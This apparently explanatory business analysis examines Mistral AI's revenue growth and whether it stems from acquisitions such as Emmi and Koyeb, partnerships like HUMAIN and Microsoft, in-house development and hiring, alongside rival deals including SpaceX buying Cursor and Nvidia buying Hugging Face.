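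In September Mistral said it was working with more than 125 large companies in 20 countries. If all of the $1 billion came from them, each would pay up to $8 million a year on average. Mensch told the committee that about 75% of revenue came from Europe, including 30% from France, and that about 20% of software revenue came from public bodies. Bergqvist said in September that growth was particularly strong in Asia and North America.

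None of this growth can be traced to an acquisition. The twentyfold rise came before Mistral made its first acquisition. Pimento's income for 2025 was about a tenth of what an average large customer would pay. Mistral does not publish separate sales figures for its cloud or its physics models, and several of its industrial customers had signed up before it bought Emmi.

The Microsoft agreement could make the effect of the purchases even harder to see. Its value and length are undisclosed, but a $2 billion agreement over five years, for example, would bring in $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's whole ARR in January. If Mistral counts such payments as recurring revenue, it could reach its target with little help from Emmi or Koyeb.

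### Partners, new staff and in-house development

Mistral developed Large 4, probably its most important product of the year, without buying another company. That makes sense, because its founders knew most about training language models. It bought companies mainly in areas where it had less experience, such as cloud software and physics.

Partnerships have brought customers and capacity instead. In August, Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) announced a collaboration with the Saudi company HUMAIN on sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia and the wider region. A local partner can open a market where Mistral has few staff, and working with one costs much less than buying a company there. But a partner keeps its own staff and technology and can later work with someone else, so it would have been hard for Mistral to build its own physics models through a partnership.

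Hiring is cheaper than either, but it is slow when candidates are scarce or live abroad. Mensch complained to the committee that every European country requires a new legal entity and has its own labour law and rules on employee shares. He had set up entities in about ten countries.

Buying European start-ups also keeps American companies from buying them. Mensch told the committee that American companies absorb the European market by exporting to it and then buying the few firms there that have developed expertise. He said a founder who sells has "in a way" failed, and criticised those who plan from the start to sell to an American company. Seven days later Mistral announced that it was buying Emmi. Mensch would presumably say that this sale is different because the profits and research stay in Europe.

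Rival companies made far larger purchases in 2026. *Zhipu's GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* reports that in June SpaceX, which also develops AI models, moved ahead with buying the coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion in stock. The price was two and a half times Mistral's valuation in September. Both companies wanted a stronger position in AI programming, but SpaceX was buying a product that programmers already used, while Mistral acquired a team of six engineers to improve its own. Cursor's owners were also due to receive shares in a listed company, which are much easier to sell than Mistral's.

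Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face in September affects Mistral more directly. Developers had downloaded Mistral's models from Hugging Face more than 100 million times by mid-2024, according to Asplund. Nvidia already supplied Mistral's chips, owned shares in the company and competed with it in physics AI. The purchase also gave Nvidia one of the main platforms from which developers download Mistral's models.
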